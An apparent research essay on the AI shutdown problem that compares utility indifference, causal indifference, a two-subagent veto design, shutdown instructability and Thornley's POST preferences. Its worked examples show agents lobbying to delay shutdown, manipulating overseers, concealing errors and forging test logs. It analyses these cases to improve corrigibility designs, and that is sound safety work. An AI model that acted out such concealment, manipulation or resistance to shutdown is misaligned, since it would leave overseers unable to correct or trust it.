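| 5 | 4 | 16% |

In each of these runs, the agent builds cars at full capacity for five steps and starts lobbying in the sixth, just before the people would press the button. It lobbies again whenever it needs more time. A more persuasive agent lobbies less because each act achieves more. With a power of 5, it gives up only four of a possible 250 cars. With a power of 0.8, it lobbies in 23 of the 25 steps, and the people still press the button at the end of the run. The amount of lobbying is therefore a poor measure of how much control the people have lost.

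With the correction, the agent never lobbies at any of the five powers Holtman shows, which range from 0.2 to 5. It builds petrol cars for six steps until the people press the button, then builds electric cars for the remaining 19.

This calculation ignores the lower weight on later rewards. The agent earns 120 in the first six steps. After the press, it would earn 380 under R_N if it ignored the button and made petrol cars, but it earns 190 under R_S by making electric cars. The payment covers the difference of 190, so the total is 120 + 190 + 190 = 500. A press at any other time also gives a total of 500, but each act of lobbying means making one fewer petrol car, which lowers the total by 2. Without the payment, the agent would get 310 if it didn't lobby and 492 if it lobbied four times with a power of 5.

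Here too, a fixed reward would have to be set exactly to remove the incentive to lobby. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the uncorrected agent doesn't try to influence the timing of the button press if an electric car is worth 2 after the press. If the car is worth 1.5, the agent lobbies for a later press, and if it is worth 2.5, for an earlier one.

### What the lobbying model leaves out

Lobbying in this model is effort that the agent spends only to change when people press the stop button. This captures one important kind of manipulation, in which an agent gives up part of its task to keep people from stopping it. But the simulated people have no beliefs about the agent's work, and lobbying can't win the agent a larger budget or spare it an inspection.

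In the reporting example, lobbying is most like concealing the error when the overseer would have helped. Both lower task utility, so an agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed does neither.

The simulated factory has no equivalent of the version with costly checks. In that version, Holtman's agent would conceal the error, as the utility-indifferent agent does, because it acts like an R_N maximiser before the button is pressed.

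### When influence is free or useful

Holtman simulates what happens when interfering with the button has a side benefit. In the third step, the agent can press the button or disable it completely, and doing either multiplies that step's production by some factor. If the factor is 0.99, the agent leaves the button alone. If it is exactly 1, the agent has no preference between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. If it is 1.01, a 1% increase in that step's production, the agent always presses or disables the button and is indifferent between the two.

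The same reasoning applies to lobbying. If a step with lobbying produced ten cars, the agent would have no preference between lobbying and ordinary production. If lobbying also secured cheaper steel, so that the factory built eleven cars, the agent would lobby in every step before the press. With a lobbying power of at least 1, the press would never come, even though the agent lobbied only to build more cars.

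Holtman proposes deterring interference by making it harder or penalising it. For example, an operations centre could keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent would treat their absence as a press of the shutdown button. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. Designers could also add a penalty whenever an object enters a safety zone around the hardware.

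These measures could work well against physical tampering, but they do little to prevent misleading reports. The agent has to report on its progress anyway, and leaving out an error takes less effort than describing it. It is hard to see how a designer could make the omission take more effort without first having a way to detect it.

### A reason to keep shutdown working

One of Holtman's additions helps with faults that matter only after a press. In another simulation, the machinery for electric cars will break in the tenth step unless the agent gives up one petrol car in the third step to protect it. With only the correction, the agent lets the machinery break and, after the press, soon can't build anything useful.

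Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 to R_N whenever an R_S maximiser in the agent's position could earn less than 5. The agent then protects the machinery. This kind of penalty could also give the agent a reason to report a fault in the machinery if only the overseer could repair it, but not if the fault left R_S earnings just above the threshold.

### Lobbying to avoid what follows a press

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes a case in which the corrected agent starts lobbying again. In this version, people replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal, and the compensation works as before. If the factory keeps building petrol cars for three steps after the update, the people conclude that something has broken and attack the petrol-car machinery.

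The agent's compensation is based on what it would earn if it ignored the update, in which case people would attack its factory. The real agent would switch to electric cars after the update, so the attack would never happen, but an earlier update still means an earlier imagined attack and lower compensation. The agent therefore lobbies to delay the update at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because an agent that planned to ignore the update would also want to delay it. The revised version of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* acknowledges that an agent can meet all six of the paper's conditions and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

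Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears again at powers of 1 and above, but the reason is less encouraging. A very persuasive agent that ignored the update could hold off the attack by lobbying afterwards, so it gains nothing by starting earlier.

A similar problem could arise with an ordinary stop button. Suppose an overseer plans, as a backup, to cut the power to any agent that ignores a press. The corrected agent would obey the press, but beforehand it plans as if it would continue its task after the press. It therefore has a reason to persuade the overseer that the backup is unnecessary.

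Holtman says it is unclear whether designers can ever fully remove this remaining incentive. He accepts the limitation mainly because the alternative, penalising manipulation directly, would require a sensor that detects manipulation without loopholes, and he doesn't think anyone can build one.

### No motive to study the overseer

In *New paper*, a forum discussion of the 2019 paper, Holtman argues that indifference also affects what an agent tries to learn. Suppose the agent notices that people may be planning to press the button. If it had an incentive to stop them, knowing which values or emotions were behind the plan would help. An indifferent agent has no such incentive, so it has no motive to spend energy finding out. Holtman adds that the task utility might still give it another reason to investigate.

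That exception matters a lot because knowledge about an overseer can also help an agent predict what the overseer will check, pay for or approve. In the version of the reporting example where checks reduce task utility, successful concealment saves the agent 1 unit. Suppose an attempt to conceal the error works half the time, and failure leads to the same checks as a report. If studying the overseer's habits would make concealment certain to work, the agent would give up to 0.5 units of task utility to study them. Indifference removes the motive to study the overseer only when the knowledge has no use apart from changing the chance of a press.

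Holtman also concedes that the agent becomes a "non-learner" on certain topics and that his design gives it no incentive to learn more about human values. If people want to press the button, something is probably wrong with the task utility, but the agent has no reason to find out what. Even an agent willing to report its errors might not know which ones the overseer cared about.

In his 2020 paper, Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". He compares the agent to a government agency that keeps awarding solar panel subsidies under the old rules until the day the policy changes, even if its staff know that the subsidies don't work. In one simulation, the agent stops production in the sixth step to build extra capacity for petrol cars, although it knows that the update will come immediately afterwards. It never uses the new capacity. Holtman sees some value in this blindness because an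 agent that ignores a coming decision won't spend resources trying to change it.

### Whether the correction would scale

A commenter on *New paper*, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, doubts that corrections like Holtman's will scale to what the commenter wants from corrigibility. The commenter compares these corrections to penalties that discourage an agent from having too much impact. Designers would have to make sure that the penalty didn't miss anything, and balance it against performance. The commenter thinks the hardest part would be making sure that a model trained with the penalty learned to follow it.

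Holtman's correction removes what the agent gains or loses when its reward function changes, however the agent might influence that change. Unlike a penalty on specific behaviours, it therefore doesn't need a list of forbidden actions.

Holtman replies that he and the commenter want different things from corrigibility. His design is meant to let people change an agent's goals without the agent resisting. The commenter is more interested in agents that learn what people want and accept feedback about it. Holtman regards these as separate safety layers and would like an agent to have both.

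Holtman agrees that a model may not fully acquire the indifference built into its training objective. He would prefer to add the correction to the finished agent. This is fairly easy if the agent explicitly searches through its options and scores each one, but he doesn't know whether it is possible for a neural network. The commenter worries that a trained model might be too opaque for this, act dangerously before it has the correction, or find a way to disable it. Holtman agrees that training in a real environment would need extra safeguards. He also says that an agent with the correction might know how to disable it but would have an incentive to keep it.

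The dispute over performance continues. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a later paper, states that existing work doesn't specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It proposes modifying an agent's goal in a different way, using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty.

The commenter in *New paper* also objects that an agent indifferent to its shutdown button could still influence people in other ways to get more reward. Holtman agrees. His example is an agent that starts a hobby club where people enjoy building engines for its petrol cars, which he doesn't consider a bad influence. He says the button is meant to let people correct bad influence once they identify it, without the agent resisting. That works only if they identify it, and an agent that gains from avoiding checks has a reason to make bad influence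 harder to identify.

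## Causal indifference and the operator who is manipulated anyway

Designers can stop an agent from managing the news (arranging for the button to be pressed in the bad cases) by basing its compensation on the situation when the button is pressed, as Holtman does. They can also do this by making the agent plan as if something outside its control determines whether the button is pressed. Neither method gives the agent a reason to protect its overseer's judgement.

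### Compensation at the moment of the press

A forum comment describes this kind of compensation without algebra. Bob is crossing London to reach Tower Bridge, where he will collect £1 for every minute left until midnight. He carries a radio receiver, and Alice, who is doing chores elsewhere in the city, carries a transmitter. If she presses its button, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. A device then estimates his travel time to both places and adjusts his reward so that he expects the same amount as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, it adds £10 for the extra 10 minutes.

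Suppose it is 11 p.m. and Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge, so he expects £40. Heavy traffic then adds 15 minutes, and he expects £25. If Alice presses the button now, the device takes the traffic into account and he still expects £25. Under the older correction from Soares and colleagues, Bob could have arranged in advance for the button to be pressed whenever he hit traffic. All his trips without a press would then be quick, and he would be paid as if every trip were worth £40.

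The comment's author claims that this fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. The author presents it as utility indifference with a known fix for managing the news, not as a new idea. The claim is narrow because Bob still doesn't prepare for a press, and won't spend even one second on a route that passes close to both places.

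Another limit, more important for honesty, is that the device needs the same information Bob has. Suppose a road closure has made his trip to the bridge 35 minutes long, but the device still uses 20 minutes. He gets £25 if he carries on and £40 if Alice presses the button (£30 at the cathedral plus the £10 adjustment). Bob now wants Alice to press the button, and he wants to keep the closure hidden from the device.

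The author suggests that an actuary who knows everything that happened could work out the payment afterwards. Holtman's model also avoids the difficulty, because his agent knows the exact probabilities of what will follow each action. But an overseer who learns about the work mainly from the agent's own reports is in a much worse position than the actuary.

The payment also compensates Bob only for the button press. If Alice would make him stop for five minutes to check his map whenever he admitted to a wrong turn, he would save £5 by keeping quiet, whether or not she pressed the button.

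### Setting the button from outside

*Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes an agent that ignores its own influence on whether a button is pressed. In the paper's example, people can press the button only at one particular time, and an imaginary three-sided die determines how it responds. With a tiny probability, the die lands on *a*, and an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability, it lands on *b*, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise, the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button is down, but not how the die landed. It receives U_N only if the die landed on *a*, U_S only if it landed on *b*, and nothing otherwise.

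Pushing the button makes no difference in any world that affects this agent's score, so the agent has no reason to press it or guard it.

One can write nearly the same objective without the die. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

The do() notation comes from the mathematics of causation and means setting something from outside while leaving its causes alone. Seeing a high barometer reading gives you reason to expect good weather, but you learn nothing about the weather by turning the needle yourself. Similarly, an agent that observes an unpressed button can infer something about why nobody pressed it, but under do(no press) there is nothing to infer. In Soares and colleagues' coin example, the arm that presses the button after tails therefore no longer helps the agent, which expects 5 with or without it.

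Taylor's formula also lets designers weight the two terms differently. If nearly all the weight is on U_N, the result is a variant of utility indifference, and the agent hardly prepares for a press. With equal weights, it prepares for both outcomes. For example, the agent could spend a little effort so that the machines on the building site can halt safely. If this effort lowers U_N by 0.1 units, and machines that keep running after a press lower U_S by 5 units, a causally indifferent agent makes the effort for a net gain of 4.9 units, while a utility-indifferent agent doesn't.

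This gives the agent a reason to report faults, but only those that U_S penalises. For example, if the overseer alone could repair the halting mechanism, the agent would gain by reporting that it was broken. Carey and Everitt say that causal indifference makes agents prepare for shutdown and avoid building subagents that would resist it, but gives the agents no incentive to inform the human properly.

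In the reporting example, a causally indifferent agent makes the same choices as a utility-indifferent one. With the button set to unpressed, the work is worth 10 if the agent conceals and x if it reports, and the term for a press is the same in both cases.

Taylor also notes that the agent will try to acquire resources before the button's state is settled and put off important decisions until afterwards, because it doesn't yet know which goal it will pursue. An overseer's trust is one way to get resources, so preparing for shutdown could make a good reputation more valuable to the agent.

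### When the overseer pushes and nothing happens

Taylor concludes that the design fails, for two reasons. One is that the agent makes bad bets, because it treats the state of the button as unrelated to whether anyone pushes it. Suppose the overseer will push the button with probability 0.6, and someone sells a ticket that pays one paperclip if the overseer pushes and the button stays up. If the button works, the ticket is almost worthless. But a paperclip-making agent calculates U_N as if the button always stays up, so it would pay up to 0.6 paperclips for the ticket.

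The other reason is that in some of the worlds where the button is stuck, people try to press it, find that it doesn't work and shut the agent down in another way. In Taylor's example, they use bombs. The bombs reduce U_N, so the agent has a reason to stop people from using them, for instance through psychological manipulation.

This can reverse the agent's choice in the reporting example. The calculation above assumed that unpressed work is always worth x after a report, even if the overseer wanted to press the button. Suppose instead that an overseer who pushes a dead button then cuts the power, which leaves the work worth 2. The overseer pushes with probability 0.6 after a report and 0.1 after concealment. Concealment is then worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, and a report in the version with help is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6. In that version, the agent reported the error to get help when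 the overseer couldn't cut the power. Now it conceals the error in all three versions, as an ordinary maximiser does.

The agent does this even if the button is perfectly reliable and the overseer will never need the backup. Taylor writes that both of her problems also affect utility indifference, which in her formula means putting nearly all the weight on U_N. The original correction from Soares and colleagues should mostly avoid this problem, because it conditions on the button staying unpressed, and if the button is reliable, the overseer almost never tried to press it in those cases. Holtman's agent does not avoid it. That agent lobbied because people would have attacked its factory if it had ignored an update. So both fixes for the incentive to manage the news can give the agent a reason to guard against what an overseer would do after a press that didn't work.

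Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but calls this brittle and unrealistic. It would also take away a backup they might need. She thinks both problems arise because the agent ignores nearly all of the real probability, and is unsure whether a better kind of indifference exists.

### Two subagents with a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell give the two halves of Taylor's formula to separate subagents inside one AI. One subagent maximises U_N under do(no press), and the other maximises U_S under do(press). Either subagent can veto any action, in which case the AI takes a fixed default action instead.

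One subagent plans as if it knows the button won't be pressed, and the other as if it knows the button will be. Each is therefore willing to give the other full control in the case it doesn't expect. As a result, the AI pursues U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Before then, it can take only actions that both subagents consider at least as good as the default. The AI presumably wouldn't build a helper that cares only about U_N, since the shutdown subagent would veto it.

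Wentworth and Lorell also argue that the AI won't try to manipulate the button, because neither subagent thinks anything can influence it. A commenter objects with a lottery in which winning yields many paperclips and also makes the AI harder to shut down. The commenter thinks both subagents would agree to keep the button unpressed if they won, since this would improve the average that each cares about. The reply is that neither subagent would see any benefit in this plan, because each acts as though it has no influence on the button. This reply seems right, because the objection would work against an agent that conditions on observing the button, but not against one that uses do().

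Even so, the authors call the claim about manipulation the least certain of their three main claims. Bets with outside agents that have ordinary beliefs about the button might give the AI a reason to influence it. Another commenter points out that the AI will lose money on such bets, as Taylor's agent does. A patch proposed in the discussion would add a third subagent, with ordinary beliefs, that only tries to make money from the AI's internal bets. Its proposer has no good argument either way about whether this would again give the AI a reason to influence the button.

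The authors list several other shortcomings:

- The AI doesn't try to keep the button or its operators working. If its actions happened to kill the operators as a side effect, it wouldn't particularly care.
- The subagents have to agree with each other, and with the operators, about what counts as a press.
- A subagent might break out and act on its own instead of negotiating. A commenter adds that each has a reason to destroy the other before the press, to get rid of its veto.
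- Designers would have to specify both utility functions, and U_S in particular has to work.
- Someone has to choose the default action and decide how much bargaining power each subagent gets. If the shutdown subagent can't do better than the default, it will veto everything else.

A commenter also doubts that the AI could make long-term investments. Suppose an action loses 1 unit in the first step and gains 10 in every later step. A subagent that is sure the shutdown comes at the second step counts only the loss. The reply is that this depends on how U_S counts those losses and gains, since the two subagents needn't value the same things.

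The choice of default also affects what the overseer learns. The obvious default is to do nothing, which presumably includes saying nothing. The shutdown subagent could then veto a lie that would make shutdown go worse than silence would. But its veto couldn't force the AI to report a fault, so it would have to bargain for the report. In the version of the reporting example with costly checks, the subagent wouldn't try, because the error makes no difference to U_S.

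### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt describe what an overseer needs from an agent of this kind. In their model, the agent makes one decision, the overseer either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent then makes a second decision. The agent can use its first decision to influence the request and its second to ignore it. Unlike Soares and colleagues, Carey and Everitt also include a utility function U for what the overseer really wants, where a value of 0 is neutral.

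The model has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down if the overseer requests it. The formal version is P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1, so it covers requests that the overseer would never actually make.
- **Vigilance:** the overseer requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that letting the agent continue is worse, on average, than shutting it down. A vigilant overseer may also request shutdown when it isn't needed.
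- **Caution:** shutting the agent down doesn't leave the overseer with an expected utility below 0. This excludes an agent that makes itself so indispensable that a vigilant overseer wouldn't dare to stop it.

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the overseer is vigilant. They prove that the overseer's expected utility is then at least 0. Their definition concerns the agent's behavior and its consequences, not its intentions, so people can test for it without access to the agent's internals.

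Vigilance depends on what the overseer knows, so it doesn't require the agent to report every fault. Suppose 10% of an agent's work contains an error, and the agent never reports errors. Sound work is worth 1 to the overseer, faulty work is worth −3, and stopping the agent is worth 0. The overseer can't tell the two kinds of work apart, so they expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 from letting the agent continue. An overseer who never requests shutdown is therefore vigilant. Honest reports would let them stop the agent only when there was an error, which would raise the expected value to 0.9.

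If half of the work contained errors, the overseer would expect −1 from letting the agent continue, and a vigilant overseer would stop it every time. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. Under their definition, this claim seems to hold only if the withheld faults are common or serious enough to make continuing worse than stopping on average.

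### An agent that manipulates and then obeys

Carey and Everitt's Example 25 is a model in which both utility indifference and causal indifference fail. Two fair coin tosses settle the background facts. The overseer's hidden preference, l, is 1 if they want the agent to continue and 0 if they want it to shut down. The variable ε is 1 if an attempt at manipulation would work and 0 if it wouldn't. The agent first chooses d₁, which is 1 if it manipulates the overseer and 0 if it doesn't. After hearing the request, it chooses d₂, which is 1 if it continues and 0 if it shuts down. The rest follows from these equations, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

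- The overseer's request: h = l ∨ (d₁ ∧ ε), where 0 is a request for shutdown
- Whether the agent keeps running: s = d₂
- The overseer's utility: U = s(4l − 3)
- The agent's task utility: R₁ = γd₁ + s
- The agent's shutdown utility: R₀ = −s
- The agent's combined utility before any correction: R = hR₁ + β(1 − h)R₀

β and γ are positive constants. β sets how much the shutdown utility counts, and γ is a bonus the agent gets for manipulating.

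These equations correct what appear to be misprints in the published version, which Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, repeats. The published request is l ∧ (d₁ ∨ ε), under which an overseer whom nobody has manipulated sometimes requests shutdown without wanting it. The published utility is s(3l − 4), which is negative even when the overseer wants the agent to continue. The published version also sets s = h, which leaves the agent's second decision with nothing to do. The corrected equations fit the authors' description of how the overseer behaves, and they give the expected utility of −1/4 that the authors report. (The authors' text puts the overseer's worst outcome at −4. It has to be −3 for the result to be −1/4.)

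The four equally likely cases work out as follows for an agent that always obeys:

| Overseer wants | Manipulation would | U without manipulation | U with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent to continue | Fail | 1 | 1 |
| The agent to continue | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown | Fail | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown | Work | 0 | −3 |
| **Average** | | **1/2** | **−1/4** |

Manipulation changes the result only in the last of the four cases, where the overseer wants shutdown but doesn't ask for it. That one change leaves the overseer worse off than if the agent had shut down at the start, which would give them 0.

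A utility-indifferent agent chooses d₁ to maximise its task utility in the cases without a shutdown request. It keeps running in those cases, so s = 1 and its score is 1 + γd₁. The score is 1 without manipulation and 1 + γ with it, so the agent manipulates the overseer. If the overseer still requests shutdown, R₀ penalises the agent for continuing, and it obeys.

A causally indifferent agent maximises E[R₁ | do(h = 1)] + βE[R₀ | do(h = 0)]. The first term is again 1 + γd₁. The second is at most 0, which the agent reaches by obeying. Its total is also 1 + γd₁, so it makes the same choices. Compensating the agent at the moment of the press gives the same total, because an agent that ignored the request would earn 1 + γd₁.

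The incentive to manipulate comes from the term γd₁. Without any correction, an agent that maximises R also gains from manipulation. Its chance of continuing rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so its expected utility rises from 1/2 to (3/4)(1 + γ), a gain of 1/4 + 3γ/4. The 1/4 comes from the lower chance of a shutdown request, and the 3γ/4 comes from the bonus. Indifference removes the 1/4 but increases the gain from the bonus from 3γ/4 to γ, because the agent now collects the bonus, or compensation for it, in every case. The gain from avoiding checks grew in the same way in the reporting example.

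### What Propositions 16 and 17 assume

Carey and Everitt also prove two positive results. Proposition 16 gives conditions under which utility indifference produces an agent that is shutdown-instructable in a weaker sense, which requires it to obey only the requests that actually occur. Proposition 17 gives conditions under which causal indifference produces an agent that is shutdown-instructable in the full sense.

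Both propositions assume that every policy the method could select leaves the overseer vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption. The proofs then use indifference to show that a large enough penalty for continuing after a shutdown request makes the agent obey.

The other conditions are stricter for utility indifference. It requires that the agent can still obey no matter what it does first, that every request has some chance of occurring under every policy, and that shutdown never leaves the overseer with a negative expected utility. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists, and assumes that the policies it selects are cautious. A causally indifferent agent gives full weight to the world with a shutdown request, so it has a reason to preserve its ability to obey, but no similar reason to preserve the overseer's ability to make the right request.

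Example 25 breaks the bridging assumption because the best first decision is to manipulate. When the agent manipulates an overseer who wants shutdown, the manipulation works half the time and the overseer gets −3. The other half of the time, the overseer requests shutdown and gets 0. A vigilant overseer would request shutdown every time, because 0 is better than the average of −1.5, but this overseer requests it only half the time.

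In this example, the overseer's request depends directly on their preference, and the manipulation interferes with the step from wanting shutdown to asking for it. The overseer's mistake therefore isn't due to ignorance, and the example is closer to a charming salesperson's influence than to a hidden error. An agent that hides errors can also break the bridging assumption if the errors are bad enough that an uninformed overseer should stop it.

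An agent can damage an overseer's judgement for reasons other than avoiding shutdown. The damage may help with the task, or it may be a side effect of something else that does. Removing the incentive to avoid shutdown is therefore not enough to protect the overseer's judgement, so Carey and Everitt's algorithm imposes vigilance as a separate constraint.

### Influence without an incentive to control

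Everitt and colleagues showed that indifference removes an agent's instrumental control incentive on the shutdown instruction. Carey and Everitt accept this result, yet the agent in their Example 25 changes the instruction in a quarter of cases. Both claims can be true because a control incentive exists only if the agent would gain from changing the instruction.

We can check this by supposing that manipulation never works, so ε is always 0. The agent still scores 1 + γ for trying and 1 for not trying, so it still tries. It is indifferent to whether the overseer asks for shutdown, like the agent whose terse logs happened to hide a fault.

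Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, use a different term, *impact incentive*, for such effects. An agent has an impact incentive on whatever it will affect, "intentionally or otherwise". Carey's thesis likewise counts influence as an impact incentive even if it is only a side effect. The indifferent agent in Example 25 has an impact incentive on the request, but no instrumental control incentive.

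Whether this agent is corrigible depends on the standard. Under Soares and colleagues' informal definition, a corrigible agent must not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. If an attempt requires aiming at a particular request, the agent in Example 25 doesn't attempt manipulation. But the overseer ends up with −1/4 whether or not the agent aimed at this result, and the behaviour fails a standard based on vigilance either way.

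In the reporting example with costly checks, the agent saves 1 unit because the overseer doesn't know about the error. It therefore has an incentive to control the overseer's belief, although it has none to control the press. In Example 25, by contrast, the agent gets the bonus for the act of manipulating, whatever the overseer believes or does.

Because of this difference, designers could address Example 25 by offering the agent a harmless action with a slightly larger bonus, which it would choose instead. A chatbot that keeps people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving might keep them longer by being more interesting. In the reporting example, however, a substitute action would have to let the agent avoid the checks even though the overseer knew about the error, and an overseer who cares about the error has good reason not to agree to that.

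### How much depends on the bonus

One could object that Example 25 proves little because it pays the agent to manipulate. The result does depend on γ being positive:

| γ | Agent without compensation | Indifferent agent | Overseer's utility with the indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Manipulates | Manipulates | −1/4 |
| 0 | Manipulates | Has no preference | −1/4 or 1/2 |
| −0.1 | Manipulates | Doesn't manipulate | 1/2 |
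| −0.5 | Doesn't manipulate | Doesn't manipulate | 1/2 |

Without compensation, the agent manipulates whenever γ is above −1/3, so it will accept a fairly large penalty to avoid shutdown. Indifference raises this threshold to 0, which prevents manipulation that carries a penalty for the agent. This is an improvement if manipulating people takes effort.

If γ is exactly 0, the indifferent agent scores 1 whatever it does. It may leave the overseer alone, but its utility function gives it no incentive to. Propositions 16 and 17 don't apply here because they require every best policy to leave the overseer vigilant, and policies that manipulate the overseer are tied for best.

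A small bonus is enough. With γ = 0.001, the agent gains a thousandth of a unit from manipulation, while the overseer loses 0.75. The agent doesn't weigh its gain against the overseer's loss, because that loss isn't part of its utility. So the objection would succeed only if manipulation almost never helped an agent with its task, even slightly.

That seems unlikely for some tasks. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Making someone reluctant to leave also keeps them talking, so the task itself makes γ positive. But in Holtman's factory, lobbying means making one fewer car, so γ is negative, which is why his corrected agent doesn't lobby.

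In the reporting example, the corresponding number is 10 − x, the task utility the agent gains by concealing the error when nobody presses the button. Its sign depends on how the overseer treats an agent that admits a mistake. An overseer who responds to reports with help can therefore make an indifferent agent more honest, while one who responds with extra checks gives it a reason to hide errors.

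## Preferences that do not rank trajectories of different lengths

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, however much they achieve before either, instead of compensating an agent for a press of the shutdown button.

### Why Thornley gives up complete preferences

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. By definition, these actions change only the chance of a press, not what the agent expects after a press or without one. Thornley's First Theorem is that, under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

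In this setting, an agent can gain only through the button press. The reporting example fits this setting only when a report has no side effects (x = 10). Thornley loosens the restriction for his Third Theorem, which states that agents patient enough to be useful will give something up now to influence a later press.

One of the six conditions, which Thornley calls Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, bears directly on honesty. As Thorstad restates it, the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in its attempts to manipulate the shutdown button. It cares about the outcomes of its actions, but not about whether it lied to reach them. An agent that disliked deceiving its overseer, regardless of the outcome, would violate this condition, and Thorstad notes that some natural responses to Thornley reject the condition.

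Thornley doesn't rely on this approach. In a post from the same year, also called *The Shutdown Problem* but subtitled "Incomplete Preferences as a Solution", he gives three reasons why it might be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to manipulating the button. The trainers may miss some manipulation and fail to penalise it. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods it met in training. Or it may already have a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, and fake the aversion until training ends. The first reason is especially serious for concealment, because trainers can't penalise an omission they never discover.

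He gives up a different assumption, that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent with complete preferences prefers work worth 10 to work worth 9 when the button is not pressed. It can be indifferent between a press and at most one of these. If that is the work worth 9, the agent prefers the work worth 10 to a press, so it has a reason to prevent one. If it is the work worth 10, the agent prefers a press to the work worth 9, so it has a reason to cause one.

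A useful agent has many preferences of this kind, so it would rarely be indifferent to a press of the shutdown button. A fixed reward for shutting down fails for the same reason. Thornley avoids this problem by not requiring the agent to value shutting down and continuing equally.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and we can tell them apart by slightly improving one of the options. One way is indifference. If two envelopes each contain three dollar bills, you don't mind which one you get, but if someone adds a dollar to one, you will want that one.

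Suppose you have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown. Raising the accountant's salary by a dollar probably won't give you one, even though you would prefer the accountant's job with the extra dollar to the same job without it. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a complete course of events for the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. If its goal is to make paperclips, it prefers making five before a noon shutdown to making four before a noon shutdown. But it has no preference between making one before a noon shutdown and making a million before a midnight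 shutdown.

A large enough pay rise would presumably settle the choice between the two careers, but no improvement, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths. This is an advantage over compensation, which somebody has to calculate correctly and keep up to date. If a POST agent's prospects suddenly improve, or it discovers that its work is faulty, it doesn't start to care about when shutdown comes.

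Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. Trainers could therefore instil POST by getting an agent to vary the lengths of the trajectories it chooses. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) uses a training reward called DReST, which penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length.

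One worry about this definition is that an agent that picks between lengths at random might also resist shutdown at random. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that a competent agent in the real world always chooses between lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories) rather than definite lengths, and that every option leaves every length possible. In the reporting example, the overseer may or may not press the button, whether the agent reports the error or conceals it. The options differ in how likely each length is and in how good the trajectories of each length are.

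He argues from probability theory that this holds generally. An agent that gave some trajectory length a probability of zero could never raise that probability, whatever evidence it saw. It might then accept a bet in which it would lose everything at that length and gain nothing otherwise.

### Paying to postpone shutdown

To explain why a POST agent wouldn't give anything up to influence when it shuts down, Thornley describes an ice cream shop that gives away a free cone. A wheel decides the flavour, and the customer has no preference between any of the flavours on it. The person behind the counter offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of the customer's choice for a dollar. The customer would decline, because the dollar buys nothing they want. Similarly, an agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths should refuse to give anything up to make one length more likely.

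The 2024 post turns this idea into a principle called Timestep Dominance. One option timestep-dominates another if it meets two conditions:

- For every time at which shutdown might come, it gives at least as much expected utility as the other option.
- For at least one such time, it gives more.

An agent that satisfies the principle prefers the dominating option.

In Thornley's example, a paperclip-making agent can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, the probability of an early shutdown is 0.9, and it makes one paperclip if shut down early or three if shut down late. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip but reduces the probability of an early shutdown to 0.1.

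| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting does at each trajectory length, and so timestep-dominates resisting.

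The 2024 post lists hiding bad behaviour as one way agents could prevent people from shutting them down, and the argument applies to deception whose only purpose is to prevent shutdown. Suppose that, in the version of the reporting example with no side effects, the agent could forge a test log to hide its error, which would lower its task utility by 0.5. If we ignore for now the effort of writing an honest report, that report is worth 0 if the overseer presses the button and 10 otherwise. The forged log is worth −0.5 and 9.5. An ordinary maximiser forges the log because this lowers the chance of a press from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises its expected utility from 4 to 8.5. Thornley's agent doesn't, because the forgery leaves it worse off at both trajectory lengths.

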